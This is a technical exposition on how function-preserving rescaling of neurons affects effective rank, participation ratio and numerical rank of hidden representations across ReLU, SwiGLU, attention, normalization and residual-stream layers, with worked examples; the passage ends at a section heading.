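# Effective rank, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension of hidden representations when neurons are rescaled

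## Hidden representations and the rescaling that leaves outputs unchanged

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers made up of neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer's hidden representation is the activations of all its neurons over a set of inputs. Layers in large language models have thousands of neurons, but their activations tend to vary together, so researchers use a single number to summarize how many dimensions a layer uses. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, list some uses of such numbers: explaining how easily a layer's categories separate, training simple classifiers on activations, designing decoders for brain-computer interfaces, and tracking representations across a language model's layers.

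The measured dimension of a hidden representation can depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activation. In many layers, one can multiply a neuron's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's output for any input. This rescaling leaves some measures of dimension unchanged but can change others a great deal.

### The activation matrix and its spectrum

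A very small network is enough to define everything needed. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. With some easy weights, the network is

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h_1-h_2.$$

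The four inputs (0, −1), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 1) produce the activation matrix

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\2&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in a space that has one axis per neuron, so the matrix describes a cloud of points, and the dimension of the representation is a fact about the shape of that cloud.

To measure the shape, first subtract each column's mean, which is 1.5 for both neurons here. The covariance matrix $C$ then holds, in row $i$ and column $j$, the average over inputs of centered activation $i$ times centered activation $j$:

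$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two neurons. The positive off-diagonal entry means that they tend to rise and fall together. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses this formula, which divides by the number of inputs. Other papers divide by one less, which multiplies the whole matrix by a constant and does no harm, for a reason explained below.

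The cloud is widest along the diagonal on which both neurons increase together, and its variance in that direction is 2. The variance in the perpendicular direction is 0.5. These variances are the eigenvalues of $C$. A layer with $n$ neurons has $n$ eigenvalues. The first is the variance along the direction of greatest spread, and each later one is the variance along the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier directions. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is 2.5 here, so the first direction accounts for 80 percent of it.

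The singular values of the centered activation matrix carry the same information as the eigenvalues on a different scale. Each one equals $\sqrt{N\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs and $\lambda$ is the matching eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are variances, and the singular values are proportional to the corresponding standard deviations. In the example, the singular values are 2.83 and 1.41. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the first singular value makes up 67 percent of the sum of singular values, while the first eigenvalue makes up 80 percent of the sum of eigenvalues. Both lists are called the spectrum, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without knowing which list it came from.

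### What people mean by low-dimensional and collapsed

The strictest count is the exact rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If one neuron always produced twice the activation of the other, the four points would lie on a line, one eigenvalue would be zero and the rank would be 1. Activations in trained networks rarely line up this exactly. Chun and colleagues point out that each extra nonzero eigenvalue raises the rank by 1, however tiny it is, so researchers prefer softer counts that give small eigenvalues little weight. The two most common are the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues, and the participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Both equal the number of neurons when every direction has the same spread, and both approach 1 when one direction has nearly all of it.

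Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) make a "low-dimensional" claim about attention outputs in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which each block adds its output. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors from each type of output and from the residual stream, and computed the effective rank from the singular values. The effective rank was about 60 percent of the available width for attention outputs and around 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In a check that doesn't rest on the spectrum alone, they removed a model's activations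 and then restored them one direction at a time. For attention outputs, restoring 39.1 percent of the directions was enough to recover over 99 percent of the lost performance, while MLP outputs needed 95.3 percent.

"Collapsed" usually implies that something went wrong in training. According to *SADL* (2026), collapse in practice seldom means that training has reduced the rank to zero. More often, it means a concentrated spectrum, near-zero activations, or worse predictions. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses "soft collapse" for representations that have full rank but effectively occupy few dimensions.

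In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained the same 768-wide language model eight times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs converged, and the participation ratio of their early layers was between 98 and 107. The three runs that failed had values of 46, 41 and 30. Their perplexities (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) were 21.6 to 39.5, against 19.0 to 19.7 for the converged runs, so perplexity alone was enough to identify the failures. But the failed runs scored better on his measure of how well the inputs that drive a unit can be read from its weights. He therefore always reports that score with the participation ratio, so that a broken model isn't mistaken for an interpretable one.

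Both claims depend on how uneven a spectrum is, and a spectrum can become uneven in more than one way. Neurons may duplicate each other's information, which leaves the cloud thin in some directions. Or a few neurons may produce larger values than the rest, which stretches the cloud along their axes even if every neuron varies independently. Either could produce a participation ratio of 30.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

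The derivation takes one line of algebra. For any positive number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Both sides equal $az$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The restriction to positive $a$ matters because a negative factor would swap the inputs that activate the neuron with those that do not.

A hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ has activation $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ and contributes $vh$ to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $a>0$ and divide the outgoing weights by $a$, the activation becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a(w\cdot x+b))=ah$, but the contribution is still $(v/a)(ah)=vh$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) writes the rule in this form. The bias has to be multiplied too. If it were not, the first neuron of the example would start to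 respond at $x_1+x_2=0.1$ instead of at 1, and the network would compute a different function.

With $a=10$ for the first neuron and the second left alone, the example becomes

$$h_1'=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1+10x_2-10),\qquad h_2'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=0.2\,h_1'-h_2'.$$

| Input | Activations before | Output before | Activations after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0, 1 | 2·0 − 1 = −1 | 0, 1 | 0.2·0 − 1 = −1 |
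| (0, 2) | 1, 0 | 2·1 − 0 = 2 | 10, 0 | 0.2·10 − 0 = 2 |
| (3, 0) | 2, 3 | 2·2 − 3 = 1 | 20, 3 | 0.2·20 − 3 = 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 2 | 2·3 − 2 = 4 | 30, 2 | 0.2·30 − 2 = 4 |

The two networks give the same outputs on these four inputs and, by the algebra, on every other input, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

Each hidden neuron's factor can be chosen independently. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for how the factors combine in a deep network: if neuron $u$ has factor $\lambda_u$ and neuron $v$ has factor $\lambda_v$, the weight from $u$ to $v$ is multiplied by $\lambda_v/\lambda_u$ and the bias of $v$ by $\lambda_v$, with factors of 1 at the inputs and outputs. The argument needs an activation function whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward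 ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that sigmoid and tanh lack this property. The parts of a transformer have to be checked individually.

### What rescaling does to the covariance

Put the factors on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, with zeros elsewhere. Every activation vector $h$ becomes $Dh$, and the activation matrix, which stores those vectors as rows, becomes $HD$. The means change by the same factors as the activations, so the centered activation of neuron $i$ also grows by $d_i$. Each entry of the covariance matrix is an average of products of two such numbers. Hence $C_{ij}$ becomes $d_i d_j C_{ij}$, or for the whole matrix at once,

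$$C\;\longrightarrow\;DCD.$$

A neuron's variance therefore changes by the square of its factor. In the example,

$$DCD=\begin{pmatrix}125&7.5\\7.5&1.25\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues, formerly 2 and 0.5, are now about 125.5 and 0.8. The first direction used to hold 80 percent of the variance and now holds 99.4 percent. The participation ratio drops from 1.47 to 1.01. Anyone who saw only the second spectrum would call this layer one-dimensional for practical purposes, although the network still computes the same function and still needs both neurons to do it. The exact rank is 2 in both versions. The correlation between the neurons has not moved either: it is 0.6 before and after, because the factors cancel when one divides a covariance by the two standard deviations.

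Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe the same freedom in terms of similarities between inputs. The table of inner products between all pairs of activation vectors is a sum of one term per neuron, and rescaling a neuron multiplies its term by the squared factor. For ReLU and related activation functions, they prove that these terms can be given any positive weights without changing the network's function.

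None of this happens if every neuron has the same factor $c$. The covariance becomes $c^2C$, so each eigenvalue grows by $c^2$ and each direction keeps its share of the variance. Effective rank and participation ratio depend only on those shares, so they don't change. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, doesn't change because the constant cancels. The same is true of nearest-neighbor estimates of intrinsic dimension, which use ratios of distances. Exact rank counts nonzero singular values, whatever their size. Numerical rank, the number of singular values above a tolerance, stays the same if the tolerance is a fraction of the largest singular value, but can change with a fixed cutoff such as 0.01. The scale-invariant measures therefore cannot detect when all of a layer's activations shrink toward zero by the same factor, which is presumably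 one reason *SADL* reports scale alongside effective rank.

Rotations are also harmless, because they turn the cloud without stretching it and so leave the eigenvalues of $C$ unchanged. In a purely linear network, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to the hidden layer, which is the starting point of *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025). ReLU allows fewer changes because it acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before it generally has a different effect from one after it. Apart from relabeling the neurons, positive per-neuron factors are the only invertible linear changes that have the same effect before and after ReLU on every possible input.

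### A property of the function, or of one way of writing it down

If a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is not a property of the function. Pal and Rai make this point about uncertainty estimates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applies it to statistics computed from activations, arguing that anyone who interprets such a statistic as a fact about the function must show that it keeps its value under every function-preserving change the architecture allows. He says that intrinsic dimension, covariance rank and effective rank each need this check separately. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, states more generally that hidden activations depend on a network and its choice of parameters, and that many such choices give the same function.

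Rescaling can also affect pruning and the distances between points. One method for shrinking a network removes the neurons whose activations vary least. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applied it to functionally identical ReLU networks whose neurons he had rescaled by factors between 0.01 and 100. The sets of neurons it kept had an overlap of 0.35, where 1 means identical sets and random choice would give about one third. When he multiplied each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights, the overlap was exactly 1, because rescaling multiplies the variance and divides the squared weights by the same amount. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, found a smaller effect on distances. He inserted an invertible matrix after the hidden layer of a small digit classifier and compensated for it in the next layer. All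 predictions stayed the same, but the average overlap between a point's ten nearest neighbors before and after was only 0.72, where 1 again means identical sets. Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on nearest neighbors, so they may change too.

A scale-dependent number can still be useful. Wang and colleagues used the directions of greatest spread to initialize sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into interpretable features, and cut the share of features that never activate from 87 percent to below 1 percent. Scale matters in that application because the autoencoder has to work with the activations the model actually produces. Training may also settle on scales that reflect what each neuron contributes. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest total squared weights among equivalent networks picks out a single geometry. But a claim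 that one model "uses fewer dimensions" than another is usually meant to be about what the models compute, and the two-neuron example shows that the participation ratio can differ between networks that compute the same function. Each measure in use therefore needs to be checked for whether it changes when a network is rescaled without changing its function.

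## Which layers allow a neuron to be rescaled

A ReLU neuron can be rescaled because multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Researchers measure dimension in many parts of a network, including after an MLP block's nonlinearity, inside attention heads, after normalization, and in the residual stream. Some of these places allow a separate factor for every neuron and some allow none, so rescaling may make the participation ratio arbitrary in some places but not in others.

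### What can pass through a nonlinearity

Let $z$ be the vector of weighted sums that enters a layer's nonlinearity $\sigma$. Suppose we multiply $z$ by an invertible matrix $A$. The next layer can absorb the change if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every }z,$$

because its weights can then include $B^{-1}$. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices $A$ qualify for several common nonlinearities.

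Their argument starts by differentiating both sides. For output $i$ and input $j$ this gives

$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big)\,a_{ij}=b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

The right side depends only on $z_j$. If row $i$ of $A$ had a second nonzero entry, changing the corresponding input would change the left side but not the right, which is impossible. So each row has exactly one nonzero entry, and since $A$ is invertible, so does each column. $A$ is therefore a permutation matrix, which relabels the neurons, times a diagonal matrix, which rescales them. The result holds for any activation function that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points.

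A single neuron can be rescaled by a factor $\lambda$ if $\sigma(\lambda z)$ is a fixed multiple of $\sigma(z)$. Every positive $\lambda$ works for ReLU and for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Only $\lambda=1$ works for the sigmoid, so sigmoid neurons can only be relabeled.

A neuron that uses GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, can't be rescaled exactly, even though GELU's graph looks much like ReLU's. GELU multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Rescaling would require $\Phi(\lambda z)/\Phi(z)$ to be constant. Both terms approach 1 for large positive $z$, so the constant must be 1, and therefore $\lambda$ must be 1. With standard normal inputs and a large $\lambda$, Godfrey and colleagues put the typical gap between $\mathrm{GELU}(\lambda z)$ and $\lambda\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$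 at about $0.127\lambda$, roughly a fifth of the typical size of $\lambda\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of transformer weight matrices that can trade scale exactly, and leaves out GELU blocks for this reason.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the ReLU case on a five-layer convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a factor applies to a whole channel. After training the network to about 87 percent accuracy, they changed one layer's weights and biases with either a random permutation and random positive factors or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The permuted and rescaled networks lost significantly less accuracy than the rotated ones. Algebra guarantees that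 some setting of the later weights compensates exactly for the permutation and rescaling. The experiment showed that ordinary training gets reasonably close to such weights, and that it compensates less well for a rotation.

In a second experiment they joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, trained from different random weights. Between the two halves they allowed only a permutation of the channels and scaling by positive factors. The drop in accuracy stayed under 10 percent at all but one layer, for networks that scored about 91 percent on their own. So networks from separate training runs seem to differ partly in the order and scale of their channels. They also differ in other ways, since an unrestricted linear map between the halves recovered nearly all of the original accuracy.

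Many convolutional networks put batch normalization before the ReLU. It standardizes each neuron over a batch of inputs, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Because it treats each neuron separately, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor $c$ does not change its activation. The gain and bias set the activation's scale, so the neuron can still be rescaled by multiplying both by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$, which preserves the function.

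### MLP blocks with a gate

Llama-style language models use a block called SwiGLU in place of a plain nonlinearity. It computes two vectors from its input $x$ and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$h=\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x),\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{down}}h,$$

where $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. The entries of $h$ are what researchers usually mean by the neurons of such a block.

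The up branch enters the product linearly. Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) therefore rescales a neuron by multiplying its up weights (and its up bias, if there is one) by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$, leaving the gate unchanged. This multiplies the neuron's entry in $h$ by exactly $c$ and keeps the output the same. Li and Shen's *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any nonzero $c$, including negative values, because no nonlinearity acts on the up branch.

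A neuron cannot be rescaled through its gate, because no single change to the outgoing weights can undo the effect for every input. Doubling a gate input of 1 takes Swish from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.4, while doubling an input of −1 takes it from −0.27 to −0.24, a factor of 0.9.

Comparisons between model families are awkward because only some families allow exact rescaling of MLP neurons. GELU doesn't allow it, so rescaling can't change the participation ratio of GPT-2's MLP neurons. In a Llama model, the ratio depends on thousands of scale factors that the model's outputs don't determine.

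### Inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The inner product of one position's query with another position's key determines the weight of the second position's value in the first position's output. The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix maps the average into the residual stream.

Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention layer's output is linear in the values. One can therefore multiply the value weights by any invertible matrix $M$ and the output weights by $M^{-1}$ without changing the layer's output, as Li and Shen describe. Per-neuron rescaling is the special case in which $M$ is diagonal. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. The shared values can have only one $M$, so each query head in the group needs the same $M^{-1}$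 in its part of the output matrix.

Queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products, so multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. For a diagonal $M$, this means multiplying a query coordinate by $c$ and dividing the matching key coordinate by $c$.

Rotary position embeddings limit which scaling factors can be used. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the position in the text, so that the inner product depends on the distance between positions. Kim notes that one common factor for a whole head still works, because scaling can come before or after a rotation with the same result. The same reasoning allows a separate factor for each pair, provided both coordinates share it, since the order would matter if their factors differed.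 A head with 128 query coordinates thus has 64 free factors instead of 128, which is still plenty to make its spectrum more even or less even. With grouped-query attention, all the query heads that share a key head must also share their factors.

### After a normalization step, or before a linear map

Most transformer blocks normalize the residual stream before they read it. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

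$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_k x_k^2}}.$$

LayerNorm, the older version found in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned bias at the end.

Only linear maps take the normalization layer's output as input, so its coordinates are easy to rescale. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives the rule that $\gamma_i$ is multiplied by $c_i$ and the next layer's weights on coordinate $i$ are divided by $c_i$. LayerNorm's bias must also be multiplied by $c_i$. Every map that takes the vector as input has to change, which means the query, key and value weights in an attention block, or the gate and up weights in a SwiGLU block. One can even set all the gains to 1 and multiply them into the next weights, as Li and Shen do before comparing models and as some analysis software does when it loads a model. Two researchers who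 measure the "normalized activations" of the same model can therefore get different participation ratios if only one of them loaded it with the gains moved.

A representation can be changed most freely when linear maps both produce it and take it as input, as with attention values. Any invertible matrix is then allowed, including one that gives every direction the same variance. The same is true when someone trains a separate linear classifier on stored activations, because the classifier's weights can undo any invertible matrix. The last hidden layer of a ReLU network also has a linear readout, but the ReLU before it limits changes made within the network's own weights to relabeling neurons and scaling them by positive factors. Cain's digit classifier was not subject to this limit because he inserted an extra matrix after the hidden layer.

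### The residual stream

The residual stream is the hardest case, and researchers often measure dimension there. Residual additions alone still allow rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues show that a ReLU network with residual connections and no normalization computes the same function after rescaling if all the layers joined by those connections use the same factors.

Normalization prevents neurons from being rescaled independently, because it divides by a length that depends on all the coordinates. In a stream with two coordinates, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a root mean square of 3.54. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 raises this to 21.4 for (30, 4) and 28.4 for (40, 3). The divisor grows by a factor of 6.1 for one input and 8.0 for the other, so fixed weights in the next layer can't correct for both. They can correct for a rescaling on every input only if it multiplies every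 vector's length by the same amount, and positive factors do that only when they are all equal. Normalization then cancels the common factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

Rotations preserve length, so they don't affect the division in a normalization layer, but the gains restrict which rotations are allowed. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which rotations and reflections of the stream leave the gains as one number per coordinate. A rotation that mixes two coordinates keeps them in that form only if the two gains are equal in every normalization layer that reads the stream. In five public models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, he found no pair of coordinates with equal gains in all of these layers. This leaves only relabeling the coordinates and flipping their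 signs for RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, the mean subtraction rules out flipping signs individually, so only relabeling and flipping all the signs at once remain. Moving the gains into the next weights first makes all rotations available again.

Sweeney confirmed these limits numerically. Across seven models, the allowed changes moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by as much as 105.8.

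The changes allowed with RMSNorm preserve the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, so effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank stay the same. Attention and MLP outputs are added to the residual stream, so they must use its coordinates and the same restriction applies to them. These changes therefore don't affect Wang and colleagues' comparison of all three.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing downstream, even if that number differs from input to input. One could therefore alter the weights that write to GPT-2's residual stream so that this shared component varied enormously, and the participation ratio would fall toward 1 while the outputs stayed the same. Subtracting each vector's own mean before computing the spectrum removes this component. Li and Shen make the same correction in the weights when they convert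 LayerNorm models to RMSNorm.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

LayerNorm's division restricts how the residual stream can be rescaled, but GPT-2 can largely do without that division. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each LayerNorm's divisor, which varies by position, with a fixed average over many positions. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models, so they replaced one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also added a training penalty that kept the spread of the coordinates similar across positions.

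The modification worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the modified models had a cross-entropy loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the modified model's loss was 2.40 and the best comparison model's was 2.37.

With a fixed divisor, the normalization step is linear apart from a constant, and one can fold it into the next layer's weights. Only linear maps then write to the stream or read from it. One can therefore multiply everything written to the stream by any invertible matrix, as long as the inverse goes into everything that reads from it. This removes the limit, so a participation ratio that was fixed in the original GPT-2 (once the mean is subtracted) is arbitrary in a model that predicts text almost as well.

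The stability of the stream's spectrum is therefore a consequence of the architecture, and is little evidence of how much the model depends on those particular scales. The original number still isn't arbitrary, because the two models compute different functions. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap in loss, and the modified GPT-2 XL did extremely badly on a few sequences in the unfiltered Pile.

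The table lists the changes allowed at each site. It omits relabeling, which is always possible and never affects the spectrum. "Spectrum measures" are effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank.

| Where the activations come from | Function-preserving changes | Can spectrum measures move? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU layer | A positive factor for each neuron | Yes |
| Sigmoid or GELU layer | None | No |
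| SwiGLU up branch or hidden product | A nonzero factor for each neuron | Yes |
| SwiGLU gate | None | No |
| Attention values | Any invertible matrix, shared within a group in grouped-query attention | Yes |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix; with rotary embeddings, a factor for each rotated pair | Yes |
| Normalized vector, after the gain | A nonzero factor for each coordinate | Yes |
| Stored activations read by a separate linear classifier | Any invertible matrix | Yes |
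| Residual stream and block outputs, with RMSNorm | Sign flips and one common factor; rotations if the gains move into the next weights | No |
| Residual stream and block outputs, with LayerNorm | One common factor, a flip of all signs, and any change to the mean of the coordinates | Only through the mean |
| Residual stream of GPT-2 without LayerNorm | Any invertible matrix | Yes |

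## Exact rank and numerical rank

Rescaling neurons by nonzero factors does not change the exact rank of a hidden representation. The same is true of any invertible linear transformation, including rotations and shears (a shear adds a multiple of one neuron's activation to another's).

The rank of an activation matrix $H$ is the dimension of the space that its columns span. Multiplying $H$ on the right by an invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change its rank. Every column of $HA$ is a weighted sum of columns of $H$, so $\mathrm{rank}(HA)\le\mathrm{rank}(H)$. Since $H=(HA)A^{-1}$, the same argument gives $\mathrm{rank}(H)\le\mathrm{rank}(HA)$. The result also holds for centered activations, because subtracting the column means before or after multiplying by $A$ gives the same matrix.

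For per-neuron rescaling, $A$ is the diagonal matrix $D$ of scale factors, which is invertible only if none of them is zero. A factor of zero would set the neuron's column to zero, and no outgoing weight could restore it. A ReLU neuron that never activates on the measured inputs is dead, meaning its column is already zero. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* that a layer with $\eta$ dead neurons has rank at most its width minus $\eta$. Rescaling can't raise this bound, because a zero column stays zero under any scale factor.

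Exact rank still depends on more than the function the network computes. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but it can add 1 to the rank.

### Why measured matrices are nearly always full rank

Exact rank rarely resolves questions about real activations, because it is sensitive to error. If $X$ has low rank and $E$ is error, $X+E$ generally has full rank, as Stewart explains in *Determining Rank in the Presence of Error* (1992). If $E$ is Gaussian noise, $X+E$ has full rank with probability 1, according to *Sparsity Order Estimation from a Single Compressed Observation Vector* (2017).

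Even without noise, rounding errors can make the computed rank of a matrix higher than its true rank. Brett (2012), in *Matrix rank default tolerance*, generated random matrices with 40 rows and 10 columns and replaced the first column with the sum of the second and third, so that the true rank was 9. The numerical library NumPy computed a rank of 10 in about 8 percent of cases. It ignored singular values smaller than the largest one times the machine precision (the relative spacing of floating-point numbers), but rounding errors sometimes pushed the singular value that should have been zero above that cutoff.

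The current default in NumPy's *linalg.matrix_rank* is more generous. It counts the singular values above

$$\text{tolerance}=\sigma_{\max}\times\max(N,n)\times\varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of rows and columns, and $\varepsilon$ is the machine precision. The documentation explains that this threshold allows for rounding in the computation, and that someone who knows of larger errors in the data may want a different one.

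The choice of threshold can greatly change the numerical rank. *CAST* (2025) counted the singular values of GPT-2's layers with eight thresholds from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$. The counts were stable for early layers but depended heavily on the threshold for middle layers, because many of their singular values lay close to it.

### How a tolerance brings scale back in

A relative tolerance cancels a scaling factor that all neurons share, as *Limits of Rank Recovery in Bilinear Observation Problems* (2026) notes for its own threshold, but not factors that differ between neurons.

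In Stewart's two-by-two example, we observe a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001, and the error is around 0.01. The second entry is smaller than the error, so the true matrix may have rank 1. Multiplying the last row by 1,000 turns the observed matrix into the identity, which looks as full rank as a matrix can, but the error in that row also grows to around 10, so the true matrix could even be zero. His usual remedy is to scale the data so that the errors in all entries are about the same size, though he warns that this isn't always easy. For activations, this would require an estimate of each neuron's noise, which the singular values alone don't provide.

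There is a limit to how far rescaling can move each singular value. Let $\sigma_i$ be the $i$-th largest singular value before rescaling and $\sigma_i'$ the $i$-th largest afterwards. If the scale factors lie between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, then

$$d_{\min}\,\sigma_i\;\le\;\sigma_i'\;\le\;d_{\max}\,\sigma_i.$$

This is a special case of a theorem that Ipsen (1998), in *Relative Perturbation Results for Matrix Eigenvalues and Singular Values*, states for scaling both rows and columns. To see why it holds, think of a singular value as an amount of stretching. Among all $i$-dimensional sets of directions, find the one whose least-stretched direction is stretched the most. That amount of stretching is $\sigma_i$. For any direction $x$,

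$$\frac{\lVert HDx\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}=\frac{\lVert H(Dx)\rVert}{\lVert Dx\rVert}\cdot\frac{\lVert Dx\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the factor by which $H$ stretches the direction $Dx$. The second lies between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$. Since $D$ is invertible, it maps the set of $i$-dimensional subspaces onto itself, so the best achievable stretching changes by a factor in that range.

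In the two-neuron example, rescaling by factors of 10 and 1 changes the singular values from 2.83 and 1.41 to about 22.4 and 1.79. They grow by factors of 7.9 and 1.26, both between 1 and 10.

The bound implies that the ratio of any singular value to the largest one changes by at most a factor of $d_{\max}/d_{\min}$. If the rescaling factors differ by at most a factor of 10, a singular value can cross a relative tolerance only if it started within a factor of 10 of that tolerance. Mild rescaling therefore can't change the numerical rank of a matrix whose spectrum has a wide gap around the tolerance, but it could if the spectrum is like that of GPT-2's middle layers.

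### A thousand neurons counted as one

Suppose we record the activations of a ReLU layer for 10,000 inputs in float32, and the layer has 1,000 independent neurons, each with variance 1. After centering, each neuron's column of activations has length about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. If the columns were exactly uncorrelated in the sample, every singular value would be about 100. Chance correlations spread the singular values over roughly $100\pm\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 68 to 132.

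The machine precision of float32 is about $1.19\times10^{-7}$, so the usual tolerance is $10{,}000\times1.19\times10^{-7}=0.00119$ times the largest singular value, or 0.16. All 1,000 singular values are far above this tolerance, so the numerical rank is 1,000.

Rescaling one neuron by a factor of 2,000, without changing the network's function, raises the largest singular value to about 200,000 and the tolerance to about 238. The other 999 singular values are still at most about 132, so they all fall below the tolerance and the numerical rank is 1.

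| Version of the layer | Largest singular value | Tolerance | Other singular values | Numerical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 132 | 0.16 | 68 to 132 | 1,000 |
| One neuron multiplied by 2,000 | 200,000 | 238 | 68 to 132 | 1 |
| One neuron divided by 2,000 | 132 | 0.16 | 68 to 132, and one near 0.05 | 999 |

The count starts to fall at a factor of about 570 and reaches 1 at about 1,100. Shrinking a neuron can remove only that neuron from the count, while enlarging one can remove all the others.

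Scaling up one neuron doesn't make the stored values of the other 999 less accurate, because, as Ipsen notes, floating-point numbers have a roughly constant relative error. Converting the same activations to 64-bit numbers before computing the singular values lowers the relative tolerance to about $2.2\times10^{-12}$ and restores the numerical rank to 1,000. A fixed relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would also give 1,000, but not if the factor were 20,000. For any relative tolerance, a large enough factor on a single active neuron reduces the numerical rank to 1.

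The default tolerance also depends on the number of inputs recorded. In float32, with more than about 8.4 million inputs, the tolerance exceeds the largest singular value, so every matrix has numerical rank 0. Wang and colleagues used a larger sample than that, but their entropy-based measure doesn't use a tolerance.

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports numerical rank at tolerances of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, which shows whether a result depends on the cutoff. But a large enough difference in the neurons' scales lowers the rank at all three tolerances, so comparing them doesn't show whether the result depends on those scales.

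### Counting the components that explain the variance

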